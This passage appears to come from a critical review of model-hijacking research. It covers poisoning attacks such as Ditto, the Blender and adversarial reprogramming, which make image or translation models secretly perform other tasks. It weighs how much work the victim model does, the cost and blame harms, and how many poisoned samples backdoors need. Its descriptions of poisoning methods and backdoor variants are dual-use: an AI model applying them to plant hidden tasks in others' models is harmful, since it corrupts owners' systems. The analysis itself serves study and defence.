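Discreteness becomes a serious obstacle when the disguise itself has to consist of words. The Blender can spread a review over thousands of tiny changes in brightness in an image, but a sentence of 20 words has only 20 places to make a change, and each change replaces or adds a whole word that a reader can see. There is also a size mismatch again, this time in the other direction. Even a small MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so a BERT model that accepts 512 tokens couldn't take one token per pixel.

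Si, Backes and colleagues (2023) ran into part of this problem in *Two-in-One*, where they hijacked text models to perform other text tasks. They say the Camouflager's approach doesn't carry over to text because adding words to a sentence can change its meaning, whereas a viewer may not notice noise in a picture, and because gradient-based methods have trouble modifying text.

The Ditto attack hides the answer in the victim model's output and leaves the inputs unchanged. Suppose the victim translates English into German and the attacker wants it to tell positive sentences from negative ones. The attacker divides the 232 German stopwords, very common words such as articles and prepositions, into a positive set and a negative set. The attacker then translates positive and negative sentences with a public service such as Google Translate, and uses a second language model to work stopwords from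 the matching set into each translation without changing its meaning too much. After training on these examples, the victim tends to use more "positive" stopwords when it translates a positive sentence. The attacker counts the stopwords, giving rare ones more weight, to infer whether the original sentence was positive or negative.

On sentences from movie reviews, this gave an ASR of 84.6%, compared with 94.4% for a language model fine-tuned openly on the task. The quality of ordinary translations hardly changed. On news articles in four topics, the ASR was 93.3%. Si and colleagues also made a news classifier classify movie reviews, with an ASR of 91.3%. They didn't need to disguise anything in that case, because English sentences look much alike.

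Ditto works because the hijacking sentences are already normal inputs for the victim, which is a text model. It wouldn't help an attacker whose hijacking task uses photographs, because the attacker would first have to turn them into text.

Text models can classify images when the images don't have to be hidden. In *LIFT*, which was not about attacks, Dinh, Zeng and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned language models on examples written as sentences that list their features. For MNIST, those features are the 784 pixel values. GPT-3 classified 98.2% of the digits correctly and the smaller GPT-J 97.0%, about the same as a standard method that works on the pixels directly (97.7%). GPT-3 still scored 96.3% when the pixels were shuffled. But a training example made of hundreds of numbers would stand out among restaurant reviews.

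Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers As Universal Computation Engines*, trained less than 0.1% of GPT-2's weights and reached 98.0% accuracy on MNIST and 72.1% on CIFAR-10. But they replaced its input layer with one that accepts image patches, which an attacker who can only submit text can't do.

Two other methods come closer to what an attacker would need. *SPAE* (2023) and *Beyond Text* (2024) translate a picture into words from a language model's vocabulary. The model then classifies the picture using a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *SPAE* reports an accuracy 25 percentage points above the best earlier result of this kind. The words reach the model through its normal text input, so in principle an attacker could use them for poisoning. However, they don't form natural sentences, and neither method disguises them.

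An attacker might get around the problem by writing new sentences instead of altering existing ones. A language model could compose an ordinary restaurant review whose choice of words depends on the picture, much as Ditto's translations depend on the sentiment. For the victim model to recognize the digit in the picture, the review would have to encode details of the picture itself, which takes far more text than encoding the digit alone. Four choices between two synonyms give 16 combinations, enough to distinguish ten digits, but the attacker would have to recognize the digit before encoding it, and the victim model would only have to decode the answer.

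No one appears to have published such an attack as of December 2026. Shi and colleagues don't mention one in their review of earlier attacks.

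## How much of the language task the image classifier does

The attack success rate (ASR) measures a whole chain of networks, and the victim model is only the last. If a hijacked CIFAR-10 model gives the right star rating for 68% of Yelp reviews, that doesn't show that the model has learned to judge reviews. With a good enough first network, an attacker could get nearly the same score from a model that nobody has tampered with.

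Suppose the attacker runs a review through an ordinary text classifier, which predicts one star, and then submits an unaltered photograph of an airplane to a clean CIFAR-10 model. The model returns "airplane", which the attacker's table maps to "1 star". The image classifier would only have recognized the picture. The text classifier gets about 69% of the ratings right and the image classifier about 94% of the photographs, so the chain would be right about 65% of the time. With handwritten digits instead of photographs, it would reach 68%, three points more than the Blender scored on MNIST.

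The Blender hides each review in a random container image, so the victim model has to respond to something other than the object in the picture. It may be responding to the text itself, or to little more than BERT's classification of the text.

### Reductions that do all the work

Philosophers of mind have argued over a similar puzzle. Some claim that a waterfall computes chess moves, or anything else, if an observer labels its states in the right way. Scott Aaronson answers in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that getting chess moves from a waterfall would require an efficient procedure for encoding the position as a state of the water and reading off a good move. Such a procedure would almost certainly solve the chess problem by itself. Aaronson conjectures that for every chess program that consults the waterfall, there is an equally good one that doesn't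 and that needs similar time and memory.

Complexity theorists exclude such empty translations by requiring that the procedure that translates one problem into another be too weak to solve the problem alone. The same rule applies to *m*(*f*(*h*(*t*))), where *h* turns the text *t* into a picture, *f* is the victim model and *m* is the label mapping. If *h* and *m* could do the language task without *f*, with about the same amount of computation, a high ASR is no evidence that *f* does any of it.

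### What BERT has done before there is a picture

The Blender breaks this rule badly, since its *h* contains a language model that the attacker has already fine-tuned on the hijacking task. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) tracked BERT's embeddings during fine-tuning on tasks such as labeling parts of speech. The clusters for different labels moved apart, so many more classifiers could separate them. If the same happens with star ratings, the reviews already form five fairly distinct groups before they reach the adapter.

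The picture would then need to encode only which of five groups was chosen, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. BERT's output provides less information than that about the true rating. A classifier that is right 69% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other four ratings, provides about 0.8 bits per review.

The attacker already has a layer that can predict the rating from BERT's embedding. Fine-tuning BERT for classification normally adds a small final layer. For five ratings and an embedding of 768 numbers, that layer has 5 × 768 weights and five biases, or 3,845 parameters in total. The attacker removes this layer, turns the embedding into an image, and trains a ResNet-18 with over ten million weights to do the layer's job.

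The ASR hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with AlexNet. They attribute this to robust features from the language model, which different victim models can pick up. That is probably right, and it means that the victim model contributes little that is specific to it. Even the multilayer perceptron, which got only 53% of ordinary photographs right, did well on the hijacking task.

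### The test without fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues reduced BERT's share of the work in only one experiment, by leaving out the fine-tuning. The ASR for Yelp on CIFAR-10 dropped sharply with two encoders and less with one, and adding more poisoned pictures did not close the gap. They give the scores only in a chart.

The drop shows that the victim model did not make up for the missing fine-tuning, but this doesn't mean it can't, because much of the useful signal may have been lost before reaching it. An untuned BERT separates the ratings less clearly, and the adapter then averages neighboring numbers and shrinks the result into a small picture.

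An untuned BERT has not been trained on star ratings, and neither of the Blender's losses uses them, so the ratings enter only as labels on the poisoned pictures. If the ASR in the test with untuned BERT was clearly above the 20% expected from guessing, the victim model must have learned which features of the text go with which rating. That would be a real but small share of the language task, since BERT would still have encoded the text. The one-encoder version is the best candidate for such a result.

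### The missing control

One could test how much the victim model contributes by training a linear classifier on the embeddings that the attacker feeds into the adapter, using the same 5,000 labeled reviews, and testing it on the reviews used to compute the ASR. If the linear classifier scores 68% or more, the victim model adds nothing to the attacker's accuracy, but if it scores 50%, the victim model does substantial processing of its own.

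Zhang and colleagues don't report this control. Their ceiling is close to it, but that figure is the accuracy of a separate text classifier trained on the entire dataset, so it reflects both the embeddings and the use of far more labeled text. Repeating the control on the untuned BERT would be even more informative, because that model hasn't already been trained to work out the answer.

A second control would replace the Blender with five faint, fixed patterns, one for each rating. BERT would predict a review's rating, and the attacker would add the matching pattern to a random photograph. A classifier trained on these pictures would only have to recognize five patterns, so it would not be judging reviews. If its ASR matched the Blender's, as seems likely, we could not tell from the published scores whether the hijacked classifier judges reviews or only recognizes patterns that encode BERT's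 predictions.

### Reprogramming without the victim

Reprogramming uses a much weaker *h*, a table that assigns each word a square of colored pixels. Neekhara and colleagues ran the control that the Blender lacks. In the supplement to their paper, they averaged the squares of all the words in a text and passed the average to a single linear layer, without an image classifier.

This is about the simplest text classifier there is. If *e*ᵢ is the square of the *i*th word, written as a list of numbers, and *w* holds the layer's weights for one class, then

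score = *w* · (1/*n*) Σ *e*ᵢ + *b* = (1/*n*) Σ (*w* · *e*ᵢ) + *b*.

Each word adds a fixed amount to each class's score regardless of its position, so word order has no effect. The hundreds of pixel values in a square are reduced to one number per class. The table compares the percentage accuracy of this linear head with that of the reprogrammed networks.

| Task | Linear head, no victim | Three trained convolutional networks | Untrained ResNet-50 | Untrained EfficientNet-B4 |
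|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (2 classes) | 89.9 | 89.2–93.5 | 68.5 | 53.0 |
| IMDB (2) | 87.8 | 80.7–87.3 | 81.1 | 50.3 |
| AG (4) | 91.4 | 89.8–90.5 | 82.4 | 24.9 |
| DBPedia (14) | 97.0 | 95.7–96.8 | 30.1 | 19.6 |
| Splice (3) | 50.4 | 92.0–95.1 | 48.6 | 50.2 |
| H3 (2) | 75.1 | 78.2–80.3 | 73.0 | 51.2 |

On three of the four text tasks, the linear head is more accurate than all three convolutional networks. The exception is Yelp, where two of them beat it by about three and a half points. The vision transformer beats the linear head by 0.2 points on AG and 0.6 on DBPedia. When the attacker hides the squares in a photograph, the linear head is more accurate than all four networks on all four tasks, so the attacker loses accuracy by sending these pictures to the victim.

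Neekhara and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because word frequencies are enough for these tasks, and conclude that the victim classifier is essential only where structure matters. That conclusion is fair, but it considerably weakens the headline claim that image classifiers can classify text competitively. The main paper describes the experiment in two sentences and gives the numbers only in the supplement.

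During reprogramming, the attacker trains only the squares, and the victim combines the words into a verdict. The linear head test shows that this combining is easy enough for a single layer to do instead, not that the victim does nothing. The attacker's table is also larger than it sounds. Each word's 16-pixel square has 768 values, while the two neural text classifiers used as baselines have 256 per word.

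### Does the victim's training matter?

If reprogramming relies on something the victim learned from photographs, it should fail on untrained networks. Neekhara and colleagues tried the same attack on networks with random weights. The convolutional networks did worse than their trained counterparts on every task, and EfficientNet did little better than guessing on most. But the untrained vision transformer remained competitive on reviews and news topics, and it got the best score of any reprogrammed network on IMDB movie reviews. That score did not depend on the owner's training.

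The untrained convolutional networks may have failed only because of bad scaling, a problem that Englert and Lazić corrected when they reprogrammed untrained networks to read digits. The layers that rescale the signals rely on averages collected during training, which an untrained network lacks. Englert and Lazić passed one batch of 50 random-noise images through each network to give these layers sensible values, and left every weight random. The reprogrammed networks then classified handwritten digits with 72% to 92% accuracy at one good setting. EfficientNet-B0, a smaller relative of the network that did so badly on text, had the highest accuracy, 91.8%. Nobody seems to have repeated the text experiments with this correction. If it helped there too, the victim's training would account for even less of the performance on text.

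### The case for the victim

The DNA results are evidence against the skeptical reading. The table of squares has only four letters, and counting them doesn't help find the boundaries between parts of a gene. In the Splice task, single-letter frequencies give 51.4% and the linear head 50.4%. About half the sequences in the standard version of this dataset contain no boundary, so both scores are roughly what always answering "neither" would get. The reprogrammed vision transformer got 95.31%. This translation is weak enough to count by Aaronson's standard, and the victim must be doing nearly all of the work that depends on the order of the letters.

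The results on H3, the other DNA task, support the same point less strongly. The transformer scores 82.6%, which is 7.5 points higher than the linear head, and the convolutional networks score three to five points higher than the linear head.

It is less clear that the victim's training on photographs helps. An untrained Inception-V3 got 91.2% on Splice, compared with 95.1% for the trained one, a difference of 19 test sequences. The other three untrained networks scored between 48% and 54%. So at least one network could process the sequences with untrained weights. Random convolutional filters, which an attacker could generate without the victim's model, respond to short strings of neighboring letters and may already be a good basis for this task.

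No comparable result exists for ordinary language. A convincing one would use a task that can't be solved by counting words, such as deciding which of two people a pronoun refers to, and an *h* that contains no language model.

### Free computing

One of the two harms that hijacking papers describe is parasitic computing, in which an attacker uses a model for free while its owner pays to run it. Zhang and colleagues argue that language tasks make this harm worse because language models are so expensive to train. But an attacker who uses the Blender has to supply the language model, since the victim's model is an image classifier.

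For every review, the attacker runs the whole Blender, including BERT, then uploads a picture and looks up the answer. To classify the review directly, the attacker would need to run only BERT and a small final layer. The hijacking therefore takes more computation than direct classification, even without counting the Blender's training. By a rough estimate, BERT needs 8.5 billion multiplications for a 100-token review, about 15 times as many as a ResNet-18 adapted to small pictures needs for the image. Reusing a Blender spreads the computation used to train it over several attacks, but doesn't reduce the computation needed for each query.

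Reprogramming has a better claim, since looking up squares is cheap. Neekhara and colleagues timed each method on a text of 500 tokens. The table gives the times in milliseconds, rounded for the CPU:

| Method | On a GPU | On a CPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1D-CNN | 2.2 | 383 |
| Bi-LSTM | 13.9 | 162 |
| Building the picture | 0.2 | 8 |

The time for building the picture leaves out the victim model's own run, so the table is misleading as a comparison of the efficiency of three ways to classify a text. It does correctly measure the hijacker's own computation, because the model's owner runs the rest, although the hijacker also has to send a picture with 442,368 color values instead of a few kilobytes of text. The table omits the important comparison, which is with the linear head. The linear head uses the same lookup followed by an average and one small layer, so it should take about as long as building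 the picture, and it doesn't need the victim model.

Little money is at stake in any case. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the value of stolen computing with the rental price of a data-center GPU, $0.992 to $2.48 an hour. At 2.2 milliseconds per text, the 1D-CNN would process about 1.6 million texts an hour, at a cost of 60 cents to $1.50 per million. The timings come from an older consumer card, so the true cost is probably lower. For DNA, where the victim does contribute, a dollar buys at least 100,000 runs of the Bi-LSTM.

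Larger models are getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and in September 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the decline at 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $100 now would cost less than $8 a year later. Any fee for querying the victim model could cancel the saving from hijacking it.

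In hijacking with images, by contrast, the victim model has to learn the digits or faces from the poisoned examples, because the Camouflager of Salem and colleagues contains no network trained on the hijacking task. The attacker therefore gets an actual classifier, but it is probably not worth the trouble of poisoning somebody's data, since an attacker who has the labeled images could train a small network instead.

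### Blame

Zhang and colleagues regard accountability as the main threat, and their argument doesn't depend on a high ASR. They say that a model still performs an unethical task even if it does so badly, and that one successful case might be enough to hold the owner responsible. They imagine a harmless classifier that endorses unethical statements. For reprogramming, Neekhara and colleagues give the example of a cloud service that an attacker uses to solve captchas and open spam accounts.

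The argument has some force, because a hijacked model contains an association that its owner never intended. An expert could demonstrate it by hiding two reviews in the same horse photograph and getting two different answers. Bad publicity can also start before any expert has examined the model.

But the accuser would have to produce the Blender and the private label mapping, because without them the model outputs only labels like "airplane" or "deer". The owner could respond by submitting the original container and getting "horse". They could also train a linear classifier on the accuser's own embeddings and show that it rates the reviews just as well without their model. Or they could swap two rows of the label mapping so that the same output changes from condemnation to approval, showing that the offensive part of the answer comes from the accuser's table.

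None of this would clear an owner of carelessness with training data. If the dataset contains 5,000 mislabeled pictures, the obvious question is how they got there, and records of who contributed what would help more than any argument about BERT. An owner whose model was only reprogrammed is easier to defend, because the weights are unchanged and, if they are public, anyone can get the same behavior from a fresh copy.

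The replies work less well against same-modality hijacking, because the model itself has learned the task, such as sorting faces, and the owner can't point to another network that did the sorting beforehand. Crossing from images to text has so far weakened the threats of both blame and free computing, although Zhang and colleagues present the extra modality as making both worse.

### How much poison is realistic

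Either harm requires the attacker to get the poisoned pictures into the training set. The Blender's 5,000 pictures made up between 8% and 50% of the data, and with only 2,500, the ASR for Yelp on CIFAR-10 fell below 60%. An attacker who only wants to embarrass the owner might accept an ASR that low or lower. Zhang and colleagues point out that how many poisoned pictures are needed depends on how accurate the hijacking task has to be.

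These quantities look very large compared with those in recent work on backdoors. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Success therefore depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data. If the same held for hijacking, 5,000 pictures might work in a collection of millions, where they would be a fraction of a percent.

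The backdoor in those experiments, however, made a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, so the model had to learn only one association with a fixed trigger. For a new task, which has no fixed trigger, the model has to sort varied examples into five classes and generalize to reviews it hasn't processed before. A few hundred examples would seldom be enough to learn that from scratch, and the result for language models doesn't necessarily apply to image classifiers.

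An attacker who publishes a dataset doesn't need to insert many images into someone else's. In the 2026 attack by Shi and colleagues, the victim downloads a small synthetic training set in which every picture comes from the attacker. This seems more plausible than an outsider slipping thousands of mislabeled photographs into a company's collection, but it works only on owners who train on a stranger's file without checking how the model behaves.

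An attacker could also make the Blender more practical by using BERT to predict the rating and marking each picture with one of five fixed patterns. The victim model would then have to learn only five associations, which amounts to planting five backdoors and might take hundreds of pictures instead of thousands. The attack would be much easier to carry out, but the image classifier would no longer be performing a language task.
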